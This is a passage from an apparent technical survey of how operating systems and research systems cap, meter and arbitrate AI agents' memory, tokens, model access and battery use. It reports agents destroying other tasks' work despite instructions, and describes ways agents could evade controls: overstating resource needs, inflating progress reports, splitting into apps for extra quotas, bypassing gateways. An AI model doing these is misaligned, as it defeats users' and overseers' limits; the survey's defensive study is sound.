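*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines leases that limit the number of protected actions as well as time, which matters because an agent can do a lot in five seconds. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), when an agent passes a permission to a helper, the helper's copy cannot last longer than the original. Applying this rule to wake locks would prevent an agent from extending its lease by starting another process.

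While an agent waits for a tool, *Continuum* (2025) keeps the model's stored work on the conversation in memory so that the model doesn't have to process the text again. It sets the term of each grant to maximise the expected benefit, based on how long earlier tool calls took. LeaseOS could similarly learn how long an agent usually waits for a remote model, instead of giving every app the same five-second term.

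Leases can also protect useful work from other agents. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeaseGuard*, studied agents that finish a new task by stopping a program or overwriting a file that another task still needs. They tested two small local models on 60 such conflicts. Even when the prompt told the models to preserve existing work, they destroyed it in 73% of cases. LeaseGuard, which checks who holds a lease on the resource before each action, reduced this to zero. The share of cases where the new task succeeded and the old one survived rose from 22% to 92%.

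When a healthy task missed its renewal, LeaseGuard let another task destroy the first task's work. This could easily happen on a phone that also limits wake time, because an agent that LeaseOS had paused, or that Doze had held back for several hours, could not renew its claim to a file. The system would need to check whether the agent was only paused or had stopped before giving the file to another task.

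## Resource controllers built for agents: AgentCgroup, Agent.xpu and Bounded Autonomy

LeaseOS inferred from processor use and error counts whether an app was doing useful work. An agent is easier to monitor because its work divides into model calls and tool calls, each with a clear start and end. Three research systems from 2025 and 2026 use this division. AgentCgroup controls the memory each tool call uses, Agent.xpu lets the user's requests interrupt background model calls, and Bounded Autonomy limits the tokens an agent can use for each part of a task.

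### What coding agents use

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the processor and memory use of the coding agent Claude Code in 144 runs on software-repair tasks. In 111 runs, the agent used the model GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU. The other 33 repeated some of those tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran in a data centre. Each run had its own container without resource limits, and the researchers recorded its usage every second.

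The median run lasted about eight minutes. Between tool calls the agent held a steady 185 MB or so of memory, and it used on average 13% of one processor core with Haiku and 8% with GLM. The large swings in memory came mostly from its tools. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but contained 98.5% of the memory bursts above 300 MB. With GLM, they took up 36% of the time and contained 67% of the bursts.

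Memory use depended on the command, not the type of tool. Looking through files added 4.5 MB on average and Git commands added 13.5 MB, but with Haiku one in twenty test runs added more than about 518 MB. In the most extreme case, a task on a medical-imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. Such bursts lasted one or two seconds. On a laptop with 8 GB, that one would have briefly taken up half the memory the agent shares with the user's other programs.

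Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks. Zheng and colleagues counted a retry loop whenever an agent ran the same test command in three or more consecutive shell calls, and found at least one in 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs. The longest loop had 56 repetitions, and in the worst case the repeated runs left 502 MB of memory unreleased. Retry loops took 7% of the running time with Haiku and 21% with GLM. Some of them were probably reasonable, since a programmer also reruns the tests after each attempted fix.

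All these figures come from a single agent program. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks, the programs that connect a model to its tools, on the same 11 coding tasks. The framework explained 53% of the variance in peak memory, and the task only 4%. MetaGPT started a median of 117 programs per tool call, while CAMEL started three, so a limit on new processes that suited CAMEL would stop MetaGPT at once. The small effect of the task seems to conflict with the 20-fold spread, but Hong's 11 tasks may have been more alike than Zheng and colleagues' 111.

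### Why the usual controls fit badly

A fixed memory limit has to be set between average and peak use. For the medical-imaging task, a limit of 4,060 MB would have left 93% of the allowance unused on average, while a limit near the average would have killed the test run. A soft limit on the whole container slows everything in it, including the agent program, because the kernel cannot distinguish the agent's steady 185 MB from the memory used by a runaway test.

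Another approach is to monitor memory pressure and kill a program when the pressure gets too high. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is too slow because it takes tens of milliseconds. Their argument is not entirely convincing, since the bursts they measured lasted one or two seconds. But at the fastest growth they measured, 3 GB a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds lets memory use grow by another 150 MB, which may be more than the device has left.

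Their stronger objection is that killing an agent destroys the conversation it has built up and requires starting a new container, which took 31% to 48% of the total time in their runs. The agent may then take a different route to the solution. But the loss depends partly on how developers build the agent. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) kept the conversation and files outside the container. On software-repair tasks, the system classified the container as safe to shut down and rebuild after 93% of the agent's actions.

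Prediction from past use is the third common method. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent wrote a different solution each time. The number of conversation turns was almost unrelated to peak memory. But a controller that knows which command comes next can do much better than one that knows only the past:

| What the TenonAgent predictor used | Share of actions above 1 GB it caught | Share of its warnings that were right |
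|---|---|---|
| Memory use of the previous action | 49% | 51% |
| The next action only | 80% | 52% |
| The next action and the history of the task | 83% | 77% |

Even the best version missed about one heavy action in six, so a controller also needs a way to handle surprises.

### How AgentCgroup handles a tool call

AgentCgroup gives every tool call its own control group inside the agent's group. Suppose an agent is about to run a large test suite:

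1. The agent can state its need in advance by setting a variable to "memory:high". For reading a file, it would set "memory:low".
2. A small program wrapped around the shell creates a temporary control group, moves the command into it and sets a soft memory limit that depends on the stated need.
3. If memory runs short, code inside the Linux kernel delays further memory requests from the less important groups. If that is not enough, it freezes them, which stops their processes without ending them.
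4. When the command finishes, the wrapper records its peak memory and duration and removes the group.
5. If the kernel had to kill the command, or held it back too long for it to recover, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the error output. The message can give the peak memory and suggest a smaller job, such as running only some of the tests.

The control code runs in the kernel so it can react within microseconds. The agent program needs no changes as long as it starts its commands through the shell, but the memory controls required changes to Linux that Linux developers were still reviewing when the paper appeared.

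A group for each tool call would also have helped with Ash's endless scripts, because the system could have seen which call started them even after that call had returned. But Zheng and colleagues do not explain what AgentCgroup does with a process that keeps running after its call returns, and the system cannot remove a group that still contains a running process.

The agent's stated need is only advisory. An agent that wrote "memory:high" before every command would get the looser limit every time without penalty, so the scheme lacks the protection against exaggeration that dominant resource fairness offers. The limit on the agent's parent group would still cap the total.

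### The first test and two later ones

Zheng and colleagues tested the kernel controls by replaying recordings of memory use from three agent runs at 50 times their original speed. One run had high priority and peaked at 421 MB. The other two had low priority and peaked at 406 MB each, for a combined demand of 1,233 MB across the three runs.

With only 1,100 MB available, ordinary Linux killed one of the low-priority runs. AgentCgroup instead delayed the low-priority runs 239 times, and all three runs finished. The reported rise in survival from 66% to 100% is therefore a rise from two runs out of three to all three. The high-priority run took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, 95% of the high-priority run's memory requests finished within 50 milliseconds, down 29% from 71.

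This test covered only step 3, because it used a recording instead of a live agent that could state its needs and read error messages. The recording also ran at 50 times normal speed, which shortened a two-second burst to 40 milliseconds and made a fast controller look more necessary than it would be in ordinary use.

Later in 2026, two other teams compared AgentCgroup with their own systems, using recorded agent decisions but running the tool calls for real. Zhang and colleagues submitted about 72 tasks within ten seconds to a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. AgentCgroup avoided crashes from lack of memory, but it took 293 minutes to finish a batch of data-analysis tasks. The same batch took 43 minutes with no special controls, including the time to repeat failed runs, and 8 minutes with TenonAgent, the team's own system. They blame AgentCgroup's fixed soft limits for the delay. A program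 that the kernel holds back keeps the memory it already has, so if many programs are waiting, none may be able to finish and free memory for the others.

TenonAgent avoids this by shutting down containers while their agents wait for the model. It also estimates how fast each container's memory use is growing and withholds processor time from containers whose growth would not fit in the available memory.

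Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TideSand*, found that AgentCgroup did about as well as simply admitting more agents than the machine could hold. Between 52% and 84% of tool calls kept their normal timing, depending on the workload. But their version could not create a group for each tool call, and they simulated the agent's response to AgentCgroup's messages, so the comparison barely tested the system's two most distinctive features.

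Both teams had an interest in their own systems doing well, and both used servers far more crowded than a personal computer running one or two agents. Zhang and colleagues also ran live agents on two Qwen models. Tasks finished sooner with TenonAgent than without it, and accuracy stayed about the same, but that comparison did not include AgentCgroup. Hong's controller has likewise been tested only on replayed recordings. No published test appears to have sent AgentCgroup's messages to live agents to see whether they choose smaller jobs.

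AgentCgroup also does nothing about energy, and its delays can keep a laptop awake for longer.

### Agent.xpu: the user's request goes first

Wei and colleagues built Agent.xpu to divide a computer's accelerators between the user and background agents. It runs one language model for all the agents, with a real-time queue for the user's requests and a best-effort queue for background work. The team tested it on a small PC with an Intel laptop chip, whose processor, GPU and neural processing unit (NPU) share 32 GB of memory.

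A language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of computation, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which mostly takes memory bandwidth. Agent.xpu normally does most of the prompt processing on the NPU and the writing on the GPU. It splits prompt processing into pieces that each take less than 100 milliseconds, so it can switch between requests quickly.

Suppose the NPU is processing a news article for a background summary when the user asks a question:

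1. The NPU finishes its current piece, which takes at most 100 milliseconds.
2. Agent.xpu notes how far the summary has got. The intermediate results are already in the shared memory, so it has nothing to copy.
3. The NPU starts on the user's question, and the GPU can help if the prompt is long.
4. While the GPU writes the answer, the NPU can go back to the article. It continues from where it stopped.
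5. Once the summary reaches the writing stage, the GPU can write it alongside the user's answer. Writing several texts together takes little longer than writing one, up to a certain number.

Agent.xpu lets background work fill a gap only if it will finish in time and leave enough memory bandwidth. To check bandwidth, it adds up the share of the maximum that each running computation uses. If the total is below 40%, it runs computations together freely. From 40% up to 70%, it runs them together only if they suit each other. At 70% or above, it runs them one at a time, starting with the user's. For example, if the user's answer uses 50% of the bandwidth and background work would use another 30%, the total would be 80%, so the background work waits.

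Agent.xpu makes one exception to the user's priority. When a background request has waited too long, it can use the GPU to process its prompt while the user's prompt stays on the NPU. Without this exception, a user who kept asking questions could block the background agents indefinitely.

#### Speed, throughput and energy

Wei and colleagues compared Agent.xpu with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running local models, which ran on the chip's main processor and treated all requests alike. When user and background requests arrived together, the average wait for the first token of the user's answer, adjusted for prompt length, was 4.6 times as long with llama.cpp as with Agent.xpu. Part of Agent.xpu's advantage must come from using the accelerators. As background requests became more frequent, the user's wait stayed constant with Agent.xpu but grew with llama.cpp, which is better evidence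 that the scheduling helps.

The background agents had lower throughput as a result, which the researchers want to improve. When there were no user requests, Agent.xpu could handle 1.6 to 6.8 times as many background requests as llama.cpp at similar delays.

Agent.xpu's effect on the battery is unclear. Wei and colleagues list peak power and energy per token among their measures but report results only for delay and throughput. Agent.xpu may well use less energy per request than llama.cpp, because in the background-only test it kept GPU use below 30% while llama.cpp occupied every processor thread. But it doesn't limit total energy use, so an agent could keep the accelerators busy all night.

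The researchers took their requests from public collections of chats, news articles and similar material and sent them at random intervals. They assumed that the user makes only one request at a time and that everything fits in memory. A laptop with many browser tabs open may not have enough free memory for this.

Each request arrives already marked as urgent or background, so a developer who wanted a faster assistant could mark all its requests as urgent. The operating system could prevent this by setting the mark itself, for example based on which app is in the foreground.

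### Bounded Autonomy: a token budget that retries cannot renew

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) limits the tokens an agent uses, wherever its model runs. It is designed to protect companies' customer-service agents from denial-of-wallet attacks.

A trusted program called the Host divides each supported kind of task into fixed subtasks. Changing a flight, for example, might consist of finding the booking, checking the fare rules and making the change. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but cannot add subtasks. The Host decides when a subtask is complete by checking the company's own records, regardless of what the agent reports.

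Each subtask receives its token budget only once, even if it retries, restarts or takes a new name. An agent therefore cannot get a larger share of a machine by registering as two users.

#### Enforcement at the gateway

A gateway outside the agent enforces the budget. All model and tool calls pass through it, and it controls the credentials for those services, so the agent cannot contact them directly. The gateway treats each model call much like a hotel treats a card deposit:

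1. It counts the tokens in the request, adds the longest permitted answer and reserves that amount. If the budget cannot cover it, the call does not go out.
2. It records the call and sends the request.
3. When the answer arrives, it deducts the tokens actually used and returns the rest to the budget.
4. It checks the result before passing it to the agent.

Because of the reservations, a subtask needs a larger budget than it ends up using. Suppose the first call uses 5,000 tokens. The second sends 6,000 and may receive up to 16,000, so the gateway reserves 22,000. The subtask therefore needs a budget of at least 27,000 tokens, even if the second answer is only 500 tokens long and total use is 11,500.

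Chen and colleagues set the budgets from normal runs. For each training task, they record the amount needed by the most demanding subtask. They then find the level that covers 95% of tasks and adjust it with a further statistical check. The budget is the larger of the adjusted level and the reservation for the first call, plus 2%, rounded up.

The system sets aside 10% of a run's tokens in a recovery pool. If a subtask runs out of budget, gets stuck in a loop or hits a temporary fault, the Host can restart it from the last verified state with tokens from this pool. The system allows three such restarts per run and never refills the pool. Total token use stays under the overall cap as long as the model provider respects the maximum answer length and counts tokens correctly.

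In the experiments, the gateway also limited each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, and each tool call to two minutes.

#### Results with and without attacks

The test covered 127 tasks in areas such as airline bookings, retail and telephone support, with live models and simulated customers. The comparison agent had the same list of subtasks but none of the budgets or checks. These are the results with Qwen3.8-Flash, using the strongest version of each attack:

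| Condition | Tokens per task without limits | With limits | Success without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Three points higher than with limits | Three points lower than without |
| Unwanted text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

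The savings were 76.9%, 22.5% and 5.1%. The limits helped most against oversized results, which would otherwise have raised use to five times the normal level. Repeated errors added only about a fifth to normal use, and most of that fitted within the budget. An attacker who can no longer increase use this way may still be able to stop the work, as the drop from 57% to 43% shows. Results with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were broadly similar.

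The recovery pool raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from between 21% and 31% to between 55% and 64%, averaged over all attack strengths. A budget that ended the task at the first overrun would have limited spending but left most tasks unfinished.

Much of this would be hard to transfer to a personal assistant. Chen and colleagues could divide the tasks in advance and measure hundreds of normal runs, but a request such as "sort out my trip" has no fixed list of subtasks. The budget also covers only one run, so an agent that woke 48 times a day would presumably receive 48 budgets unless the operating system added a daily cap. An assistant whose developer has a separate account with a model provider could also bypass the gateway unless the phone blocked that connection.

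### What each system caps, meters and arbitrates

| | AgentCgroup | Agent.xpu | Bounded Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps | Memory, for each tool call and for the agent as a whole | No total; only how much of the GPU it occupies | Tokens for each subtask and each run, plus calls and time |
| Meters | Peak memory and duration of each tool call | Memory bandwidth, from estimates made in advance | Tokens read and written in every model call |
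| Arbitrates | Between high-priority and low-priority work when memory runs short | Between the user's requests and background requests | Nothing between programs |
| Place of enforcement | Linux kernel, with a wrapper around the shell | The program that runs the local model | A gateway between the agent and its services |
| What it relies on from the agent | A truthful statement of need, for the best result | A correct mark on each request | Nothing |

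The systems cover different resources, so a computer could use all three. For an overnight coding agent with a local model, AgentCgroup would control the resources its test suites use, Agent.xpu would put its model calls in the best-effort queue, and Bounded Autonomy would limit its total tokens. The token budget would also indirectly limit the energy the local model uses. But none of them would stop a script like Ash's from keeping the laptop awake.

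### Telling the agent why it was held back

AgentCgroup relies on agents to adjust their plans when they read its error messages, which is plausible for memory. If a test suite needs 2 GB because it runs four groups of tests at once, an agent that reads "peak memory 2 GB, try a smaller scope" can run the groups one at a time and stay near 500 MB.

The same advice would be wrong for an energy limit. Four small test runs use at least as much energy as one large run, and probably more, because each has to start up separately. A message about an energy limit should instead suggest waiting until the device is charging or dropping the less important tests.

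Slowing an agent down without telling it can also mislead it. Li and colleagues studied agents that make programs faster by timing different versions. When they rescored the agents' finished programs on an overcrowded machine, the scores changed by 77% on average, some up and some down, although the programs were identical. An agent that timed its work under such conditions could easily keep the slower version.

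TideSand, their own system, delays an agent before its tool call starts. It sits between the agent and the model and reads which tool the model has chosen. A light action, such as reading a file, runs immediately. For a shell command, TideSand estimates the processor time from the agent's last three heavy calls and holds the model's reply until the machine has room. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow model. The command then runs at normal speed, and in the same scoring test the average change was only 4%.

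A phone could use this method to hold an agent's heavier commands until the user had finished a video call. As with a deferred lease in LeaseOS, the agent would receive no refusal to work around. But it could not choose a lighter command either, and it might act on old information after a long delay. The phone could therefore leave a short delay unexplained, but it should explain a delay of several hours and give an expected time.

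Bounded Autonomy offers indirect evidence that the conditions an agent faces after it reaches a limit affect whether it succeeds. In a recovery attempt, the model receives a fresh summary of verified facts instead of the history that led to the failure. It also receives more tokens, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these two changes.

Feedback works only if the agent responds sensibly, and Steinder and Franke cite research showing that models cannot reliably find and correct their own mistakes. An agent that reads "try a smaller scope" might still rerun the same test suite 56 times. Feedback can reduce the work wasted when an agent hits a limit, but the system still has to enforce the limit when the agent ignores the feedback.

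## Google's and Apple's limits on background use of the phone's own AI model

Google and Apple already limit background access to the phone's built-in language model, which background agents are likely to use. Google refuses all requests from apps in the background, while Apple allows a limited number. Both companies enforce these limits in the system software that runs the model, so apps and agents cannot change them.

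### One model for all apps

Language models are too large for every app to include its own. The smallest useful models take up about 1 GB, and the ones Google ships take up 3 to 4 GB, according to Google's Muntenescu and Gaymond in *Gemini Nano on device* (2026). Android phones that support Google's Gemini Nano therefore keep one copy, which a system service called AICore runs for all apps. An app sends AICore a prompt and gets back an answer. Features such as scam detection, smart replies and summaries of recordings rely on the same service, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. Over 140 million devices have Gemini Nano, according to Android Developers Blog (2026).

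Apple lets apps use its on-device model through the Foundation Models framework. In a question session that samhenrigold (2025) transcribed in *WWDC25 Machine Learning and AI Frameworks group lab*, an Apple engineer gave longer battery life and shorter delays as reasons for having all apps share one model.

Sharing the model also lets the system meter requests and decide between them in one place. Gaymond said that AICore queues requests and gives priority to the app the user is looking at. Apple's systems limit how many requests the model handles at once. In *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer said that requests beyond that limit may have to wait but do not return an error.

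Gaymond considered 10 to 20 uses a day harmless to the battery, but warned that running the model nonstop would drain the battery fairly quickly. He gave no measurements. As a rough guide, Hu, Tu and colleagues put a short answer from Gemma-2-2B at 99 joules. At that rate, 20 answers would use just under 4% of a 15-watt-hour battery, and an agent that needed one every half hour would use almost 9% a day. Google expects the next Gemini Nano to use up to 60% less battery than the current version, but an agent that calls the model several times per run could easily cancel out that saving.

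### Android's three refusals

Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* describes three errors that an app can receive when it asks for Gemini Nano:

| Error | Cause | What an agent could usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| BUSY | Too many requests in a short time | Wait, and wait longer after each further refusal |
| PER_APP_BATTERY_USE_QUOTA_EXCEEDED | The app has used up a longer-term quota, such as a daily one | Leave the remaining work until the quota resets |
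| BACKGROUND_USE_BLOCKED | The app is not the one in the foreground | Keep the job until the user opens the app |

The background block applies even to an app that is running a foreground service. Suppose an assistant is sorting the user's mail and shows a notification about it. When the user switches to a news app, the assistant can keep downloading mail but can no longer use Gemini Nano to identify which messages matter.

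Google does not publish the size of either quota. The longer-term quota applies to the app's uid, the number by which Android identifies an installed app, according to Google's error reference, *GenAiException.ErrorCode*. An agent therefore can't enlarge its quota by starting more processes under the same uid. Separately installed apps normally have different uids, so a developer who split an agent into two apps would presumably get two quotas.

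The error's name suggests that the longer-term quota measures energy, but Google does not explain what it counts. If it counts requests, a one-line question would use as much of the quota as a long document. An agent could then do more work within the same quota by combining small requests into large ones, without saving much energy.

The reference page also lists an error for an agent that reaches a maximum number of turns without a final answer. Google doesn't state the maximum there, but such a limit would have helped in Pham and colleagues' experiment, where no repair succeeded after step 60.

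### From a missing quota to a background block

In May 2025, Google's *GenAiException.ErrorCode* included only one of the three errors, BUSY. An app received it both for sending too many requests and for sending any request from the background. Google's September 2025 overview attributed the background refusals to "the current lack of background usage quota" and did not mention a battery quota. By 2026, the overview had dropped that phrase and listed the two new errors.

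Background apps could not use the model under either version, and the main practical change is that they can now learn why. An agent that receives BACKGROUND_USE_BLOCKED can stop retrying at once. In 2025, an agent that received BUSY could not tell whether waiting would help. Google advised exponential backoff for BUSY, which means waiting longer after each failed attempt. An agent that started with a one-second wait at 11 p.m. and doubled it each time would have made 14 more attempts by 7 a.m., and one that retried every minute would have made 480. All of these attempts would have been useless unless the user opened the app.

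The improvement is incomplete because the current reference page still describes BUSY as also covering background use. In addition, the published error descriptions don't include a time when the app may try again.

The word "current" in the 2025 text suggested that Google might add a background quota later. Google may have removed the word because it decided against a quota, or only because someone rewrote the paragraph when the new errors were added. Gaymond's talk suggests that some background use is possible. He said that background requests wait in AICore's queue, and mentioned people who process large batches overnight while the phone charges. The written version of the talk notes that this conflicts with the public documentation. Gaymond may have been describing what AICore can do for the phone's own features, or for developers with special access.

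A blanket block is easy to enforce and leaves little room for argument about how much background use is reasonable. But, as documented, it also applies to a phone charging overnight, when an agent could use the model without draining the battery or distracting the user.

### Charging AICore's work to the app that asked for it

When AICore runs the model for an app, a simple meter would attribute the energy to AICore. Jetstream's *Android AICore* reports a possible change, based on a new permission called ATTRIBUTE_WORK_TO_OTHER_APPS that the site found in the files of a March 2026 AICore update. According to Jetstream, the battery use from summarising a recording used to appear under AICore and will now appear under the Recorder app.

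The permission's name fits this interpretation, and Gaymond also said that the system attributes the battery impact to the app. Neither proves that the battery screen is now correct, since an app can hold a permission before using it. A tester could check this by summarising the same recordings before and after the update and comparing the figures for the two apps. The result would show whether a user whose battery has drained can tell which assistant to restrict.

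### Background time on iOS

On an iPhone, an agent first has to get any background time at all. According to Apple's *Finish tasks in the background*, iOS by default suspends apps that the user has left, and a suspended app gets no processor time. An app can ask for several kinds of background time:

| Kind | What starts it | Possible use for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| App refresh | The system, guided by when the user tends to open the app | Fetching new messages shortly before the user looks |
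| Background push | A notification from the app's server, delivered when the system chooses | Fetching a document that has changed |
| Processing task | The system, only while charging if the developer asks for that | Running a model on the day's notes |
| Continued processing task | The user, by an explicit action in the app | Finishing a long export or report |

For the first three kinds, the system decides when the app runs, based on conditions such as battery level, temperature, network access and what else the device is doing, so an agent can't count on waking every half hour. iOS also favours apps that people open often. This puts an assistant that people rarely open at a disadvantage, as Android's standby buckets do. If the user removes the app from the app switcher, iOS holds back its background pushes until the next launch.

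Siri and the Shortcuts app can also run actions, which Apple calls App Intents, inside other apps. Apple's *A Summary of the WWDC25 Group Lab* says each action can run for up to 30 seconds on iOS, not counting time spent waiting for the user, and has no time limit on macOS. Thirty seconds is enough to add an appointment but often too short for an agent that has to call a model several times.

### The rate limit on Apple's model

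An app that has obtained background time can call Apple's on-device model, but only up to a limit that Apple has not published. Apple's staff have described it in several ways:

- Apple's summary of the 2025 session states that there was no rate limit on foreground requests but there was one on background requests.
- In *Rate limit exceeded when using Foundation Model framework*, Ziqiao Chen of Apple's developer relations team quoted a colleague who said that the limit applies when the device is on battery and the app is running in the background.
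- In a 2026 session, transcribed in WWDC Index's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), an Apple engineer said that background tasks can use the model but may receive a rate-limit error, particularly if the system is busy.
- The engineer in the 2026 forum thread advised developers to assume that iOS might slow down or cancel excessive background requests.

These statements are compatible if the system adjusts the limit as conditions change. In *On Performance & Backgrounding*, an Apple engineer gave temperature as one such condition and added that developers cannot influence the decision. A changing limit allows more background work when the device can spare the power, but it also makes the success of an agent's next request unpredictable.

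Apple's model handles at most 4,096 tokens at a time, including its answer, so an agent can do less with a fixed number of background requests than it could with a model that accepts longer prompts. An agent with twenty emails of 1,000 tokens each could fit about three into a request and would need seven requests to read them all.

### Requests that the system treats as background

The strongest complaint about the limit, *Overly strict foundation model rate limit when used in app extension* (2025), came from the developer of a Safari browser extension. The extension called the model in response to user actions, so users were waiting for the answers. It reached the limit after four requests spaced 30 seconds apart.

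An app extension is a small part of an app that runs inside another program. Safari was on the screen instead of the developer's app, so the system apparently treated the requests as background work. An agent built into a browser or keyboard could have the same problem.

The error message for exceeding the limit wrongly cited a safety guardrail, and the developer found the real cause only in the system log. An agent might respond to this message by rewriting an acceptable prompt and sending it again, adding to the requests that had triggered the limit. The developer asked Apple to document the limit, name it in the error and state when it was safe to try again.

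In a follow-up post, the developer reported reaching the limit even when the device was plugged in, which conflicts with the account Chen quoted. The developer argued that waits of a minute or more rule out valid uses and make the feature too unreliable to offer. One developer's tests can't establish how common the problem was, but they show that someone may be waiting for a result even when the app is in the background.

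A later case suggests that small details of an app's design can affect whether a limit applies. In *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC* (2026), a developer called Enderlyn describes using an Apple model to classify photos as people took them. After 12 to 18 photos, every request from the camera screen failed until Enderlyn restarted the app. Waiting did not help, but the same code worked elsewhere in the app. The failures stopped when Enderlyn moved the analysis to a separate sheet on top of the camera view. An Apple employee guessed that the system had been treating the requests as background work. If so, changing how the app displayed the work avoided the limit without reducing the amount of work.

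### Continued processing tasks

iOS 26 introduced a kind of background time that suits longer jobs, the continued processing task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to compare 30 rental listings and then leave the app:

1. The user taps a button to start the comparison. Apple requires an explicit action for each task, and a preference the user set earlier does not count.
2. The assistant submits the task with a title that the user will see. If the system cannot run it yet, the task waits in a queue, unless the developer has asked for it to fail immediately.
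3. The system displays the progress on the screen, for example 12 of 30 listings, and the user can cancel at any time.
4. If progress is slower than expected, the system asks the user whether to continue. If the assistant reports no progress at all, the system ends the task.
5. When the device runs short of resources, the system ends the tasks with little or no progress first, according to Apple's *BGContinuedProcessingTask*. This can happen abruptly, so the assistant should save each comparison as it finishes.

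This works much like a lease that the app renews by making progress. But LeaseOS had to infer whether an app was doing useful work, while iOS has the app count the units of work it finishes. This count is a better measure for jobs with a known number of parts. It would also detect an assistant stuck waiting for a website that never responds.

Progress reports can be unreliable because the app does its own counting. In Apple's sample code, a loop adds one to the number of completed units on every pass. An agent that rewrote the same paragraph a hundred times could report steady progress from 1% to 100%. Agents also often cannot predict how many steps a job will take. If a user asks for a cheaper flight, the agent could count searches, but the tenth search may bring it no closer to an answer than the first. Counting results that the system can check, such as files converted or tests passed,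 would be more reliable.

When a job progresses slowly, someone also has to answer a prompt from the system. A user who has started a two-hour job and gone to bed will not see the prompt, and Apple does not explain in the talk what happens then.

Continued processing tasks are a good pattern for long jobs that a user has just requested, because the user can see what the agent is doing and can stop it. They don't suit an assistant that checks for urgent mail by itself, because Apple tells developers not to use them for automatic work such as backups or photo syncing. An agent could instead do some of that work in an ordinary processing task while the phone charges. Neither kind of task clearly exempts an agent from the rate limit on Apple's model, since Apple's engineers said the limit applies to background tasks in general.

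### Models outside the quotas

AICore's quotas apply only to requests that go through AICore. An Android app can also run its own model with Google's LiteRT-LM software. Android's general limits on jobs, wake locks and memory still apply, but they allow an app in regular use ten minutes of ordinary jobs in any four hours. The app could run its own model at full speed during that time, although Google would not let it send any requests to Gemini Nano from the background.

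This could defeat the purpose of the block. Google optimises Gemini Nano for each supported phone, but Muntenescu and Gaymond warn that developers who choose their own model have to measure its effects themselves. A less efficient model would use more energy for the same answer, and the phone might have to hold it in memory alongside Gemini Nano. The download size will discourage many developers, but those making an assistant that people install for its AI features have more reason to accept it than those making a shopping app.

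Chen explained in *Using FoundationModels framework in Extensions* that on iOS, a model supplied by the developer counts towards an extension's memory limit, while Apple's model doesn't. This makes it harder for a small extension to avoid the rate limit on Apple's model by running its own. A full app has more memory, and on some devices it can use the GPU in the background through a continued processing task. It could use that time to run its own model even if iOS was limiting its requests to Apple's.

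Apple's 2026 software also lets developers connect other companies' models to the Foundation Models framework. The staff member who replied to Enderlyn wrote that the system limits background sessions with any model. If so, using a different model through the framework would not avoid the limit, but an app could still contact a cloud service directly whenever iOS let it run.

Moving the model to a data centre protects the battery much better than running a second model on the phone. The main concerns then become money, network use and privacy, which a phone's battery quota doesn't cover. Cloud models can have their own quotas. Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for larger models, has a daily allowance, and developers have had trouble predicting when they will reach it. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, a developer, vocaro, described tests on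 a beta of macOS 27. The service answered 501 requests in 15 minutes but began refusing them later that day, after a total of 786. Restarting the program and leaving it idle for almost five hours had not reset the count.

That day, the function that reports the remaining quota gave the status as below the limit in all 1,517 readings, including those taken while the service was refusing requests. In October 2026, another developer reported the same mismatch on the released version after about 450 requests. An agent that made ten model calls in each of 48 daily runs would send 480 requests a day, so it could reach such a limit without any warning. According to vocaro, the allowance belongs to the user and covers all of Apple's AI features. If so, a background agent could use it up and leave the user without the cloud model for the rest of the day. A separate, smaller allowance for background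 requests would prevent this.

### Windows agent workspaces

Microsoft's preview of agent workspaces for Windows runs each agent in a separate session under its own account. Microsoft describes the workspaces as lightweight, with processor and memory use "scaling based on activity", which means only that a busy agent uses more than an idle one. Microsoft's page on the feature lists no cap, share or quota for the processor, memory or battery.

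Windows Latest (2025) found that the setting that turns on the feature warns that it may affect performance. Microsoft told the site that agents would use a limited amount of memory and processor time but gave no figures, so a user cannot tell whether an agent that uses half the processor is working as intended.

The missing limits matter more on a computer that several people use. Only an administrator can turn on the feature, but it then applies to everyone with an account on the machine. An active Copilot conversation can also make Windows warn a person who tries to shut down the computer that someone else is still using it. Microsoft lists both this and the problem that keeps the computer from sleeping as known issues.

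Microsoft's security principles for agents require permissions to be specific and limited in time, and require Windows to log what each agent does. The principles cover access to files and services, not resource use. But the separate accounts for agents would make resource limits easier to add, because Windows could measure and cap everything that runs under an agent's account without working out which of the user's programs the agent had started.

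## The EU decision on rival AI assistants' access to Android

Google decides how long Android apps may run in the background and how often they may use Gemini Nano. It also makes Gemini, an assistant that competes with some of those apps. A strict limit on background work saves battery, but if Google exempts Gemini, it also makes every rival less useful. Google therefore has a commercial reason to set strict limits and give its own assistant generous exemptions, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a limit is fair or self-serving.

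Bruegel (2026), a Brussels research institute, points out that people generally carry only one mobile device, so a company needs access to that device to serve them. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services the same access as its own services to 11 Android features, including background execution and on-device models.

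### Legal basis and deadlines

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that places extra duties on "gatekeepers", the companies behind the largest digital platforms. Under Article 6(7), the maker of a major operating system must give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. Article 8(2) lets the Commission specify what a gatekeeper must do to comply.

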